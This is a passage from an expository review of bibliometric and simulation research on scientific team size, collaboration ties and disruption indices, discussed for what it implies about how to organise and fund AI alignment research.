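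Half of the 60 versions adjusted for reference count and half didn't, because Leibel and Bornmann think either choice could be wrong. If large teams cite more because each additional author adds favourite papers, analysts should adjust for it. But a small team may cite little because its idea has few predecessors, and adjusting would then remove part of the effect under study. For example, Jorge Hirsch's 2005 paper, which introduced the h-index for measuring a scientist's output, had only six references and started a line of research. Analysts can't use a formula to determine which explanation is right, because that depends on why authors leave references out.

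### Scoring one reference at a time

Huang and Xie go further in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (October 2026). They argue that once analysts handle reference lists properly, small teams lose their advantage and large teams are more disruptive. They studied about 47 million papers in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, all with at least five references and one citation.

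They first confirmed that average D falls as teams grow. They then showed that D falls steeply as reference lists lengthen, becomes negative at about 11 references, and flattens out near zero beyond about 30. To see how much of this fall was automatic, they shuffled who cited whom while keeping each paper's numbers of references and citations almost unchanged. About 85% of the fall remained, even though the shuffled network held no information about which papers were disruptive.

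Longer reference lists can explain the effect of team size only if larger teams have them. In Huang and Xie's data, they did in the 2010s, when solo papers averaged 36 references and papers with ten or more authors averaged 43. In the 1980s, however, solo papers averaged 25 and papers from the largest teams averaged 22. Wu and colleagues found lower D for larger teams in that decade too, so longer lists are a less convincing explanation for it. The averages can still mislead, because a larger share of solo papers may have very short lists, where D is highest.

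Huang and Xie then randomly deleted references from papers by larger teams until their reference counts had the same distribution as those of solo papers. When they recalculated D, it rose with team size instead of falling. This happened with citation windows of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 30 years, and with no limit, so a short window can't explain the reversal.

The deletion itself could raise the scores of larger teams more than those of solo authors. Suppose a paper by ten authors has 30 references, and most later papers that cite it also cite one particular predecessor. If Huang and Xie delete half the references at random, there is an even chance that they delete the predecessor. Later papers that cited both would then seem to cite only the ten-author paper, and its D would rise. A solo paper that had 15 references from the start would keep its most important predecessor. Huang and Xie acknowledge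 that deletion raises D and changes which references remain, and they compare only the direction of the slope, but uneven deletion could change that direction too.

Lin, Li and Wu's results give some reason to suspect this. They also adjusted for reference count over long windows, but they used a regression and deleted nothing, and their slope stayed negative. The two analyses covered different years and used different rules for including papers, so the comparison isn't conclusive. It does show that different ways of "accounting for references" can give opposite results.

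Huang and Xie also propose the one-reference disruption index, or 1D. It applies the formula for D to a paper and one of its references at a time, ignoring the others, and then averages the scores.

In the earlier example, suppose eight of the ten outside papers cite A and two cite B. The score against A is (6 − 4)/(6 + 4 + 8), or 0.11. None of the ten papers that cite the new paper also cite B, so the score against B is (10 − 0)/(10 + 0 + 2), or 0.83. The average, 1D, is 0.47. Adding C, with a score of (8 − 2)/(8 + 2 + 10), or 0.30, lowers 1D only to 0.41, while D fell from 0.10 to −0.07. So 1D removes the automatic penalty for a longer reference list. It also gives the same paper a much higher score than D does, mainly because only two papers cite B.

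Average 1D rose from 0.19 for solo papers to 0.25 for papers with ten or more authors. It rose with team size in the health, life, physical and social sciences, and in every decade from the 1970s to the 2010s.

Huang and Xie tested 1D on six collections of papers that experts had recognized as breakthroughs. For each collection, they reported the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that 1D scores a randomly chosen recognized paper higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect measure would give 1.

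| Recognized papers | Number tested | AUC of D | AUC of 1D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Award (computer science) | 38 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Nobel Prize | 468 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Lasker Awards (biomedicine) | 99 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Test of Time awards (computer science) | 276 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| *Physical Review* milestones | 270 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| *Science* Breakthroughs of the Year | 318 | 0.26 | 0.95 |

These results count against D, which ranks most *Physical Review* milestones and *Science* breakthroughs below ordinary papers. They also show that 1D identifies famous work very well. But that work may not be famous for disrupting a field, since a prize can also go to the best development of an existing idea. Huang and Xie recognize that prizes may reflect influence or importance.

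They also found that Nobel-winning papers had an average of 6.45 authors, compared with 2.22 for papers from the same decades and broad fields. The comparison shows that large teams do prize-winning research, but a broad field such as the physical sciences includes both costly experiments and theory that one person can do alone.

### The reply from Wu's group

Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) answered in the same month with *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, which returns to the sodium condensate paper by Davis and colleagues. Shortly after another team produced the first condensate, in rubidium, Davis and colleagues made one in sodium that was more than a hundred times larger. This looks like a clear case of development, and the paper's D is −0.55 in OpenAlex data. But its score on the new measure, 1D (which Lin, Yang and Wu write as oneD), is +0.61.

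The scores against single references show why. The score is −0.59 against the rubidium paper, which has more than 5,000 citations, but +0.89 against a paper on a magnetic trap, with about 350, and +0.96 against one on an optical trap, with about 150. Each reference counts equally in the average, so a few technical papers with far fewer citations can outweigh the discovery that the new work extended.

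Lin, Yang and Wu prove that this must happen. Suppose *N* later papers cite the new paper. Of these, *a* also cite a certain reference, while *b* other papers cite that reference alone. Then N_F is *N* − *a*, N_B is *a* and N_R is *b*, so the score against that reference is

*d* = (*N* − 2*a*)/(*N* + *b*).

*d* is negative only if *a* is more than half of *N*. Since *a* can't exceed the reference's total citations, *C* = *a* + *b*, a reference with fewer than half as many citations as the new paper can't produce a negative score. The score is at least 1 − 2*C*/*N*. If a paper has 1,000 citations and one of its references has 50, the score is at least 0.90. This holds even if every paper that cites the reference also cites the new one, which is the pattern that should indicate development.

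Most reference lists contain a few very popular papers and many obscure ones. As a list grows, it tends to gain more obscure papers, and 1D moves towards +1. In 9.4 million journal articles, Lin, Yang and Wu found that 1D rose with list length even among papers with the same number of authors. Huang and Xie also report that 1D rises with reference count, but they think longer lists may contain different kinds of references. Either way, larger teams now cite more, so their longer reference lists could explain at least part of the rise in 1D with team size. The new measure thus has a similar problem to the one it was meant to solve, but the bias runs in the opposite direction.

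The same proof suggests another explanation for the high AUCs. If a paper has many more citations than its references do, its 1D must be high. Recognized breakthroughs usually have many citations, so 1D would pick them out even if it contained no information about disruption. Huang and Xie showed that reference count alone can't separate recognized from ordinary papers. Running the same test with citation count would show how much of their result is due to fame. Papers by larger teams also get more citations, so fame could help explain the rise with team size.

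Lin, Yang and Wu also tested both measures on 511 Nobel-winning papers. D was negative for 107 of them, and 1D was positive for 106 of those 107. In distinguishing the Nobel papers from 50,000 random ones, D had an AUC of 0.78 and 1D had an AUC of 0.97. When they dropped the minus sign from negative values of D, its AUC rose to 0.89. Much of the gap therefore arises because D gives low scores to important developmental papers, as it is supposed to. A fairer test would be whether 1D can distinguish the papers that scholars called disruptive in the 2019 survey from those they called developmental.

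The proof is sound, but the reply's defence of D is less convincing. Lin, Yang and Wu report that D shows no consistent trend as reference lists grow, but Petersen and colleagues found that longer lists push scores towards zero, and Huang and Xie found a steep fall in a larger set of papers. The range of list lengths may explain part of the disagreement, because Huang and Xie's curve is steep only for short lists.

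The reply's most useful test compares papers that have the same number of references, without deleting any. Lin, Yang and Wu took papers with exactly 20, 30 or 40 references and identified those in the bottom 5% of D, the most strongly developmental. At each reference count, papers by several authors were more likely than solo papers to be in this group, and the difference was largest for teams of ten or more.

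This is more direct evidence for the claim that large teams develop than for the claim that small teams disrupt. A small team's paper can fall outside the bottom 5% because it had no noticeable effect. To show that small teams disrupt more, Lin, Yang and Wu would need to repeat the comparison for the top 5%.

They would also need to consider citation counts. Suppose 1,000 papers cite a paper's references but not the paper itself. If another ten cite both, D is −10/1,010, or about −0.01. If another 500 cite both, D is −500/1,500, or about −0.33. Only papers with many citations can reach either end of the scale, so large teams, whose papers get more citations, might be common at both ends. Publication year is another possible cause. The test pools papers from 1900 to 2015, and a solo paper with 30 references may come from a different period than a ten-author paper with 30. Huang and Xie had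 apparently not replied by early December 2026.

### What the index leaves out

Some critics reject the whole approach. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) argues that even a D of 1 need not indicate disruption, because changes in how authors cite could produce it. Authors cite papers for many reasons, including politeness, criticism and habit. Missing data can also produce extreme scores. If a database has lost a paper's reference list, N_B and N_R are zero, so D is 1.

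The same index lies behind a widely reported 2023 finding that science as a whole is becoming less disruptive. *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026) describes the dispute over that finding, and INSEAD, the business school where the finding's lead author works, has published a defence. The survey of scholars suggests that D captures something in clear cases. But the dispute about team size depends on tiny differences between average teams, and the survey gives much less reason to trust D for those.

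Even a perfect measure of disruption wouldn't measure homogenization. If a small team published a new training method and everyone in the field adopted it, cited only that paper and dropped all earlier approaches, the paper would have a D near 1 and the field would have become more uniform. A developmental paper that revived an unpopular approach could have a negative D and make the field more varied. Evidence that small teams disrupt more would therefore be evidence about where new directions start, but not about how many the field pursues at once.

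Neither side has shown that changing a team's size would change its work. Huang and Xie say their results aren't causal, and comparisons within a single career don't establish causation either. A scientist may pursue a strange idea alone because nobody else will join, and join a large team when a promising idea needs equipment. The strange idea would then explain both the small team and the high disruption score, and breaking up a large team would leave its members with the same ideas. A funder could test the effect of size directly by randomly assigning similar proposals to small or large teams and following them for years.

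Huang and Xie's conclusion also covers only papers, so it doesn't address the 2019 findings for patents and software. The choice of citations does, however, weaken the patent result. The restriction to papers matters for alignment because some of the field's most useful products, such as monitoring tools and training methods, may appear as software or stay inside a company.

The citation evidence therefore gives alignment funders little reason to prefer small or large teams in general. The best estimate of team size's effect on D is slightly negative and much smaller than the differences between individual authors, so whom a funder supports probably matters more than how many people share a project. The work may also determine the team size. A conceptual argument may need one person, while training and testing a large model may need dozens, and D can't show which kind of work the field lacks.

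The field also could not use D to learn in time whether it had chosen well. Leibel and Bornmann note that a paper's score can take more than ten years to settle. Many alignment papers are younger than that, and some leaders of AI companies expect AI to take over AI research before today's papers reach that age.

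## Ties between teams: evidence from whole scientific fields

Studies of team size treat all three-author papers alike, even if one trio has shared a laboratory for years and another has just met. Other studies have measured who works with whom, or how a whole field distributes its attention, and compared this with how reliable or original the work was. None of them assigned ties at random, so something else could explain both the ties and the results.

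### Why independent confirmation counts for more

When two laboratories report the same result, the evidence is stronger if they could easily have disagreed. Laboratories that share authors are likely to share techniques, materials and expectations, so they will often make the same errors. People may also hesitate to publish a result that contradicts a co-author.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and each laboratory confirms 80% of true claims and 30% of false ones. One confirmation raises the chance that the claim is true to 73%, and a second, independent confirmation raises it to 88%. But if the second laboratory has a 50% chance of copying the first one's answer, its confirmation raises the figure only to 79%. If it always copies the first answer, the figure stays at 73%.

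In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) tested this on published claims that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a human gene. They compared 51,292 of these claims, from 3,363 articles, with the results of LINCS L1000, a programme that used automated experiments to measure how thousands of compounds affect genes. A claim counted as replicated if the programme found an effect in the same direction. Guessing would be right about half the time. They found that 56% of the claims replicated, or 60% when they kept only effects that held across the programme's experimental conditions.

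Papers agreed with each other far more often than that. Two papers on the same claim agreed 88.9% of the time if they had no author in common and 98.9% if they did. Because papers that share an author almost always agree, a reader learns very little from their agreement.

To measure independence, Danchev and colleagues took every pair of papers on a claim and divided the number of authors they shared by the number of distinct authors across both. The independence score is 1 minus the average of these overlaps. Suppose A, B and C write one paper, B, C and D write another, and E and F write a third. The first two papers share two of four authors, an overlap of 0.5, and the other two pairs share no authors. The average overlap is 0.17, so the independence score is 0.83. The average overlap is a kind of network density in which the nodes are papers instead of researchers and links can be partial.

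They calculated the score for 2,493 claims that several papers supported. The odds of replication were 6.3 times as high for claims with the most independent authors as for those with the least, enough to raise a 50% chance to 86%. Claims also replicated less often when a few people had written most of the papers about them. The odds for the most centralized claims were 0.36 times those for the least centralized, enough to lower a 50% chance to 26%. A claim with many supporting papers, all from a centralized community, had about the same predicted chance of replicating as a claim supported by a single paper.

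The main confounder is that scientists choose what to study. Outside laboratories may take up results that seem to hold under many conditions and ignore those that appear only in one laboratory's cells. Some selection does seem to occur. Claims that only one paper ever reported matched the automated experiments 60% of the time, while claims that later gained strong support matched them 72% of the time as first reported. Danchev and colleagues adjusted for how much each effect varied between experimental conditions, which addresses part of the problem.

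The cause hardly matters to someone reading the literature, because independently confirmed claims are safer to rely on either way. It matters more to a funder, because if outsiders simply pick the stronger claims, funding more independent teams would show which claims are weak without improving the original research.

Sharing authors is also a much closer tie than exchanging results. Two laboratories that read all of each other's papers still count as independent if nobody has written with both. Danchev and colleagues came closest to measuring exchange when they compared reference lists. Claims whose papers drew on different earlier work had 5.5 times the odds of replication, but this difference largely disappeared once they controlled for centralization and the number of supporting papers. The study is therefore stronger evidence against letting one circle of authors confirm its own claims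 than against fast sharing.

Danchev and colleagues also note a drawback of independence. People who have worked together before spend less effort on coordination and are more likely to win funding and finish their projects.

### Clustering on Broadway

Replication shows whether claims are right, but a field also needs new ideas. The best-known evidence that ties can help creativity up to a point and then harm it comes from musical theatre. In *Collaboration and Creativity*, Uzzi and Spiro (2005) studied the 2,092 people who created 474 new Broadway musicals between 1945 and 1989. They linked people who had worked on the same show in roles such as composer, director or choreographer, and removed anyone who had been inactive for seven years. In an average year, about 500 people were active, with 29 links each, so the network's density was only about 0.06.

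Uzzi and Spiro didn't use density as their measure. They asked how far the network resembled a small world, in which people form tight clusters but can still reach anyone else in a few steps. Their small-world quotient, Q, compares the real network with a random one that has the same team sizes and the same number of shows per person. For 1945 the calculation runs as follows:

- Whenever two people had both worked with a third, there was a 0.287 chance that they had also worked with each other. In the random network the chance was 0.077, so the clustering ratio is 3.7.
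- The average path between two people was 3.13 steps long, compared with 2.23 in the random network, so the path ratio is 1.40.
- Q is the first ratio divided by the second, or about 2.6.

The random network is necessary because everyone on a show is linked to everyone else on it, which produces clusters even when people choose their shows at random. A clustering ratio above 1 means the same people keep meeting on different shows. The path ratio changed little over the 45 years, so changes in Q mostly reflect these repeated meetings.

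Success rose with Q and then fell. A show was about 2.5 times as likely to make a profit when Q was near 2.6 as when Q was near its minimum of about 1.4. Critical success peaked at a Q of about 2.3, where it was roughly three times as likely as at the minimum. Uzzi and Spiro adjusted for factors including the team's past hits, the size of the production, the theatre's location and the state of the economy. They think that good material doesn't spread when teams have few ties, and that very many ties make everyone's material alike and leave little room for newcomers.

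The rise is better supported than the fall. About 85% of the shows opened when Q was below its best value for profits, and all the seasons in which Q exceeded 2.6 fell between 1945 and 1949. Only 70 shows opened in those five years, and anything else unusual about Broadway in the late 1940s would look like an effect of too many ties. As a check, Uzzi and Spiro looked at 1919 to 1930, when Q averaged 4.8. About 90% of new shows flopped then, compared with about 75% when Q was near its best value. This fits their theory, but they had no data to adjust for other differences between the two periods.

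Television could also explain part of the rise. Uzzi and Spiro describe how television and Hollywood competed for Broadway's audiences and drew away its artists, which broke up regular partnerships. This could have reduced both repeated ties and hits. Adding a steady time trend didn't change their results, but television's pull may not have been steady.

Like Broadway's artists, scientists work in temporary teams of specialists, carry techniques from one project to the next and often return to old partners. Their outcomes are less alike. Audiences tire of styles they have seen before, so sameness directly reduces a musical's success, whereas a correct scientific result stays correct when others use it. A musical is also judged within weeks, by the people whose opinion determines its success. Alignment researchers may wait years to learn whether a method works, and in the meantime their peers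 may like it because it is familiar. The study is therefore a reason to look for a peak in science, but its best value of Q can't serve as a target.

### New partners and distant partners

In *Structural Diversity Drives Disruptive Scientific Innovation*, Peng, He and colleagues (2026) tested density directly, though only within teams. For each of 260 million papers, they identified which coauthors had written together in the previous five years. They calculated the density of these earlier links and the team's "structural diversity", the number of separate groups divided by the number of authors.

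Teams with the same density can have very different structural diversity. Suppose a paper has six authors, and six of the 15 possible pairs have worked together before, giving a density of 0.4. If those six links form two separate trios, the team combines two groups and its structural diversity is 0.33. If they form a ring, all six authors belong to one group and its structural diversity is 0.17.

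The outcome was the disruption index, D, whose meaning is in dispute. When Peng and colleagues averaged D over papers with similar scores, structural diversity explained 62% of the variation between the averages and density explained 0.1%. But averaging removes most of the differences between papers and makes a weak relationship look strong. For individual papers, an increase of one standard deviation in structural diversity was associated with an increase of only 0.025 standard deviations in D. Peng and colleagues counted citations for only five years and did not adjust for the length of reference lists, and both choices can change the sign of the team-size result.

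The same comparison on 690,972 computer science papers, which are closer to alignment, showed a larger but still modest difference. Among papers matched on year, team size and authors' experience, the quarter with the highest structural diversity averaged 0.06 on a standardized version of D, and the quarter with the lowest averaged −0.06. Matching can't account for unmeasured causes, such as a surprising idea that attracts people from separate groups.

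A policy change offers a possible way around this problem. In 2012 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) made it easier for multi-institution projects to get funding. Peng and colleagues compared 18,267 NSF-funded computer science papers from 2010 and 2011 with 23,191 from 2012 and 2013. The average number of separate groups per team rose from 2.10 to 2.28, and D also rose.

This is weak evidence that the new ties caused the rise in D. Peng and colleagues had no comparison group of papers unaffected by the policy, so any other change in computer science or its citation habits could have produced the same pattern. Research also takes years, so many of the papers from 2012 and 2013 probably came from grants awarded under the old rules. Peng and colleagues treat this analysis as a check on their main result, not as a definitive estimate of cause and effect.

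A new link may also help less if it spans a long distance. Lin, Frey and Wu (2022), in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, compared teams in one city with teams spread over several, using 20 million papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents from 1976 to 2020. The share of papers with a positive D was 28% for teams in one city and 22% for teams more than 600 kilometres apart. For patents, the shares were 67% and 55%.

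Most of this gap reflects differences in who works remotely and on what. When Lin and colleagues adjusted for field, period, team size and the individual author, among other things, the shares were 20.4% for local teams and 19.5% for remote ones. For patents, they were 58.2% and 56.5%. Lin and colleagues didn't adjust for the length of reference lists, so the objections to D also apply here, but they found a similar pattern when they looked instead for papers that introduced new scientific concepts.

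Some journals print a statement of each author's contribution. Lin and colleagues collected 89,575 of these, so their evidence on what people do in a team doesn't depend on citations. Among 21,373 scientists who had published in both local and remote teams, 63% helped to conceive the research when they worked locally and 51% when they worked remotely. The share who performed experiments hardly changed (42% and 43%). In remote teams, the least and most cited authors were especially unlikely to conceive research together, while in local teams the gap in citations had no effect.

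These comparisons don't establish cause, since a project may go remote because the idea already exists and needs a distant specialist to carry it out. But they suggest why more links don't always bring more new ideas. Remote teams were more likely to cross disciplines (36% compared with 29%) and to include people with few collaborators in common, so they had more knowledge to combine, but they seem to have shared less of it when deciding what to study. The results of Peng and colleagues and of Lin and colleagues are compatible, because a team of new acquaintances in one building would do well by both measures.

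### Field size and density

*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examined 90 million papers in 241 subjects and found that the most cited papers become entrenched as a field publishes more. This problem of large fields is easy to mistake for an effect of close ties. In electrical engineering, the top 0.1% of papers received 1.5% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, compared with 5.7% when it published 100,000.

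The list of leading papers also changed less in larger fields. Chu and Evans ranked the 50 most cited papers in each field and compared each year's ranking with the next. The correlation was 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000. The share of new papers with a positive D fell from 49% to 13% over the same range.

Chu and Evans propose two explanations. Readers who can't keep up with new papers may judge each one by its relation to famous papers, so authors present their work as extending the famous ones. And when many new ideas arrive at once, they may compete so strongly that none holds people's attention long enough to spread.

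Some of the stability may be a statistical effect. In a small field, only a few citations may separate the tenth paper from the fortieth, so chance can reorder the list every year. Age may also contribute, since fields usually grow as they get older and may settle on a set of classics for other reasons. In the simple comparison, each tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation by about 0.25. Chu and Evans's *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* also compares each field with itself, adjusting for the calendar year. In that comparison, a tenfold increase raised the correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing, so most of the simple relationship came from age and from lasting differences between fields.

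They also followed individual electrical engineers. When the field was ten times larger, a citation by the same author was about two percentage points more likely to go to a paper in the top 0.1%. The change therefore can't be due only to newcomers with different habits.

Chu and Evans measured a field's size by its number of papers per year, not the ties between its researchers. Density, the share of pairs of researchers who know each other, usually falls as a field grows, as it did in the fields that Bettencourt and Kaiser tracked. Entrenchment therefore increases as density falls. A better explanation for entrenchment than personal ties is that everyone reads the same famous papers, much as the members of March's simulated organization all learned from one code. Cutting personal ties wouldn't help with that, and might make it worse if researchers relied on famous papers even more.

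An entrenched canon also isn't quite the same as homogenization, because a field with a fixed list of classics may still pursue many approaches.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The conservative turn in science*, come closer to measuring the range of ideas. They analysed 816 million citations among 56 million papers from 1960 to 2025 and assigned each paper to up to three of 252 subfields. At the start of the period, half the pairs of subfields from different broad domains, such as the physical and social sciences, had no citations between them. By the end, almost every pair had some, so the density of the network of subfields was close to 1.

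Over the same decades, papers increasingly combined closely related subfields. Citations between papers with no subfield in common fell from 50–60% of the total to 20–30%. Citations between papers with partly overlapping subfields, where each paper had at least one that the other lacked, rose from 20–40% to 50–60%. The subfields that cited each other also became closer in meaning, judging by a language model's representation of their abstracts.

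These two trends might show narrowing under very high connection, but they could be unrelated. One citation is enough to connect two subfields, so almost every pair will eventually be connected as the number of papers grows. The average strength of the connections barely changed. The fall in distant citations could also come from the labels, if the catalogue assigns more subfields to recent papers, which would make overlap more likely. And when two subfields become closely connected because combining them has worked, later citations between them look like caution even though researchers have learned something.

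Zhang and colleagues also discuss a 2025 study of 41 million papers by Li and others, in which papers with more unusual combinations of topics tended to be less disruptive. Peng and colleagues found that papers whose references cross disciplines have higher disruption scores (D). The two studies measured combination differently, but their conflicting results are another reason not to treat disruption as a measure of variety.

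A field's age can also confound direct studies of density. According to *The hidden structure of innovation networks* (2026), which examines collaboration among inventors, high density often goes with mature or well-integrated fields. If dense fields turn out to explore less, it may be because their members have already found what works. Analysts need several measures of the network to separate size from structure. *Modular versus Hierarchical* (2025) uses ten to describe collaboration in mathematics, including how sharply a topic's researchers divide into schools of thought and how many of them belong to a dense core. However, it relates these measures to a topic's popularity, not to the range of approaches within it.

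### Moderate and very high connection

Only Uzzi and Spiro's Broadway study tested whether an intermediate level of connection works best. But they fitted a parabola, which has to turn downward after its peak and so can show a decline where success only levelled off. Danchev and colleagues used a model in which the chance of replication could only rise or only fall as independence increased, and Peng and colleagues fitted straight lines for their main results. None of these studies identifies a density above which a scientific field does worse.

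The studies are not very independent of each other either. James Evans co-wrote the replication study, the study of large fields and the 2019 paper on team size, and Lingfei Wu co-wrote the 2019 paper and the study of remote teams. Three of the studies also rely on D for at least some of their results, so an error in that index would affect all three.

The evidence suggests that the number of ties in a field matters less than what each tie connects. On Broadway, success was lowest when few artists carried material between teams. In biomedicine, claims were least reliable when the same people wrote most of the papers about them. A field can add ties that carry material between teams without having the same people write most of the papers on a claim. For example, an alignment group could share its code and results with everyone and still leave the confirmation of its main findings to people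 who have never coauthored a paper with its members.

Those people would also need to use different methods. In the drug and gene data, the odds of replication were 6.3 times higher for claims tested by the most varied methods than for claims tested by the most similar ones, the same ratio as for independent authors. A separate team that reruns the same code on the same model can catch an error in the original run, but it will repeat any mistake in the design of the test.

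## Sharing results and settling too early: models and group experiments

Simulations and group experiments can compare networks more fairly than studies of real scientific fields can, because experimenters decide who sees whose results and can give several networks the same problem. Nobody can rerun a real field with different connections between its members. The problems used in simulations and experiments are far simpler than real research, so the findings apply to research only if it shares the features that produced them.

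### Zollman's model

The most influential simulation comes from the philosopher Kevin Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), who adapted a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Researchers choose between an old method, whose success rate they all know, and a new one that is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each starts with a random belief, which is a probability that the new method is better. Every round then has three steps:

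1. Researchers use the new method if they think it more likely than not to be better, and otherwise the old one.
2. Those who use the new method get a batch of successes and failures.
3. All researchers update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. They use their own results and those of the people they are linked to.

The rounds continue until everyone uses the old method or everyone is more than 99.99% sure that the new one is better. Work on the old method yields no information about the new one, so if all the researchers give up on the new method, they get no further evidence that could change their minds.

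Zollman illustrates the danger with four medical researchers who give a new treatment probabilities of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 of being better than the old one. Only the last two think it is probably better, so only they test it. The new treatment really is better, but both get a discouraging result, which is 40% likely if the treatment is better and 60% likely if it is worse. Each result multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.6, so together they lower the most optimistic researcher's odds from 1.94 to 0.86, a probability of 0.46. All four now prefer the old treatment, and nobody tests the new one again. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her probability would have been 0.56 and she would have kept testing. The chance that both results are discouraging is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

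Zollman then simulated communities of up to about ten researchers, running each network 10,000 times. The new method was always the better one. Rings reached the right answer most often and complete networks least often. The philosopher Jonathan Weisberg repeated the simulation with ten researchers and got success rates of 97% for the ring and 89% for the complete network. When complete networks succeeded, they took far fewer rounds.

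The wheel, a ring in which one member is also linked to everyone, did worse than the plain ring but better than the complete network. Complete networks have no central figure whose bad luck could mislead everybody, so the harm doesn't depend on having one. Zollman also tried every possible network of three to six researchers. Among networks of six, density predicted success better than any other common measure, and how unequally the links were distributed had no relationship with success.

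Sparse networks did better because their members were slower to switch methods. Zollman compared the complete network of six people with the most reliable network of that size. After a disappointing round, four times as many people switched methods in the complete network. When only one person was still testing the new method, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody testing it a round later. Good results also spread slowly in a sparse network, which is why the reliable networks took so long.

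Sparse networks are more reliable than dense ones only when the new method is better. When the old one is better, every community eventually settles on it, and extra links only speed this up. In a field where most new ideas fail, a sparse network would therefore often delay agreement without making it more reliable.

### One bad result among six researchers

A made-up example shows how bad luck affects the two networks. Six researchers compare a new method with an old one that works 50% of the time. Each represents their belief about the new method's success rate with a Beta(3,2) distribution, which has a mean of 3/(3 + 2), or 0.6. After a new result, researchers add the successes to the first number and the failures to the second.

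One of the six researchers publishes a result of 3 successes in 10 trials. Anyone who sees it updates to Beta(6,9), whose mean is 6/15, or 0.4, and stops testing because the mean is below 0.5. In a complete network, all six stop. In a ring, only that researcher and two neighbours see the result, so the other three keep testing.

Suppose the new method actually works 60% of the time. A batch of ten would contain three or fewer successes about one time in 18, so the result was bad luck. In the complete network, no researcher ever finds this out. In the ring, suppose that every later batch has 6 successes in 10. Each of the author's two neighbours has one neighbour who is still testing. After one more round, the author's neighbours hold Beta(12,13), with a mean of 0.48, and after two rounds Beta(18,17), with a mean of 0.51. They start testing again, and one round later their results lead the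 author to resume testing too.

If the new method instead works only 40% of the time, the six were right to quit. The three who continue in the ring each see 4 successes in 10 trials and stop after one round, so the ring wastes 30 trials. That is a small loss compared with the complete network's in the case where the new method is better, because the complete network abandons it permanently.

The case depends on one result being published before the others. If all six had run ten trials before anyone published, and the other five had each recorded 6 successes, the complete network would have pooled 33 successes in 60 trials. Everyone would hold Beta(36,29), with a mean of 0.55, and nobody would quit. Links spread a misleading result, but they also spread the results that correct it. Which effect matters more depends on how much evidence arrives before people decide.

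### How hard the problem has to be

Rosenstock, Bruner and O’Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, tested how far Zollman's result depends on the numbers he chose. In his simulations the new method worked 50.1% of the time and the old one 50%. Rosenstock and colleagues tried success rates up to 70%, batches of 1 to 6,000 trials, and communities of 4 to 100 researchers, with at least 10,000 runs for each setting. Three things determined how much the ring gained over the complete network:

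- **The gap between the methods.** With ten researchers and batches of 1,000, the ring's advantage was under two percentage points when the new method worked 51% of the time. It vanished at 52.5%.
- **The size of each batch.** Smaller batches gave the ring a larger advantage, because short runs of data mislead more often.
- **The number of researchers.** With a hundred, the complete network succeeded in 99.12% of runs and the ring in 100%. The complete network took 20 rounds on average and the ring took 1,977.

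A short calculation shows why the first of these matters so much. When the true rate is 50.1%, a batch of 1,000 has fewer than 500 successes, and is therefore misleading, about 46% of the time. At 52.5%, this happens only about 5% of the time. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the complete network succeed more often than the ring in this model, but over most of the range both almost always succeeded and the ring just took longer.

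They conclude that sparse networks help only with hard problems, and they doubt that anyone can tell which real communities face such problems. Some of alignment probably does, since only a handful of people may be working on a particular conceptual approach, and their evidence is often too weak to distinguish it from its rivals.

All the errors in these simulations come from chance, and more data will eventually correct them. Neither the ring nor the complete network protects against a flaw that everyone's tests share.

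Other assumptions can reverse the ranking. In a 2016 model by Kummerfeld and Zollman, researchers sometimes try the method they think is worse. In communities of eight, rings did better when researchers did this 5% of the time, and complete networks did better at 35%. Rosenstock and colleagues found that these differences fade as the problem gets easier. They cite another model in which more links helped when some researchers were biased and only wanted to win the others over. *Information Aggregation and Social Networks* (2026) finds that density can help or harm people who reason perfectly by Bayes' rule, depending on what kind of information they have.

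Rosenstock and colleagues find it odd to share less data when good data are scarce. They would rather let everyone see all the data and prevent early agreement in other ways. Some researchers could continue with an approach that looks unpromising, or the field could require a minimum amount of evidence before dropping one. This is a good argument against secrecy as a policy, but the alternatives need people who will keep working on something they expect to fail, and employers who will let them.

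### Why diversity should be temporary

Zollman extended the idea in 2010 with a model in which the success rates of both methods are uncertain. He argued that a community needs transient diversity, a spread of approaches that lasts long enough to test them and then gives way to agreement. Without this diversity, a community may drop the best approach too soon. If the diversity never ends, many members keep using an approach that others have already shown to be worse.

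His historical example is the cause of stomach ulcers, which *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) also discusses. Early in the twentieth century, some doctors blamed acid and others blamed bacteria. In 1954, a large study by Palmer found no bacteria living in the stomach, partly because he used a stain that shows them poorly. Most researchers then abandoned the bacterial theory. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it about thirty years later and eventually won a Nobel Prize.

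Zollman suggests that the truth might have come out sooner if fewer people had read Palmer, but the case of John Lykoudis makes this less certain. Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, treated ulcer patients with antibiotics from 1958, apparently with great success, but he could not get his results published, and the authorities fined him. So at least one person was still exploring the better approach. He lacked a way to get his results to others and have them taken seriously, and fewer links would not have provided that.

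Stubbornness can also prevent a group from abandoning an approach too early. When Zollman gave his simulated researchers much stronger initial beliefs, the ranking of the networks reversed, and complete networks became the most reliable. Stubborn researchers kept testing after a bad result, so early agreement was no longer a danger, and they needed everyone's evidence before they would change their minds. In sparse networks, they often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. The best density therefore depends on how firmly people hold their views. If alignment researchers already belong to camps that rarely change their minds, more contact between the camps is likely to help.

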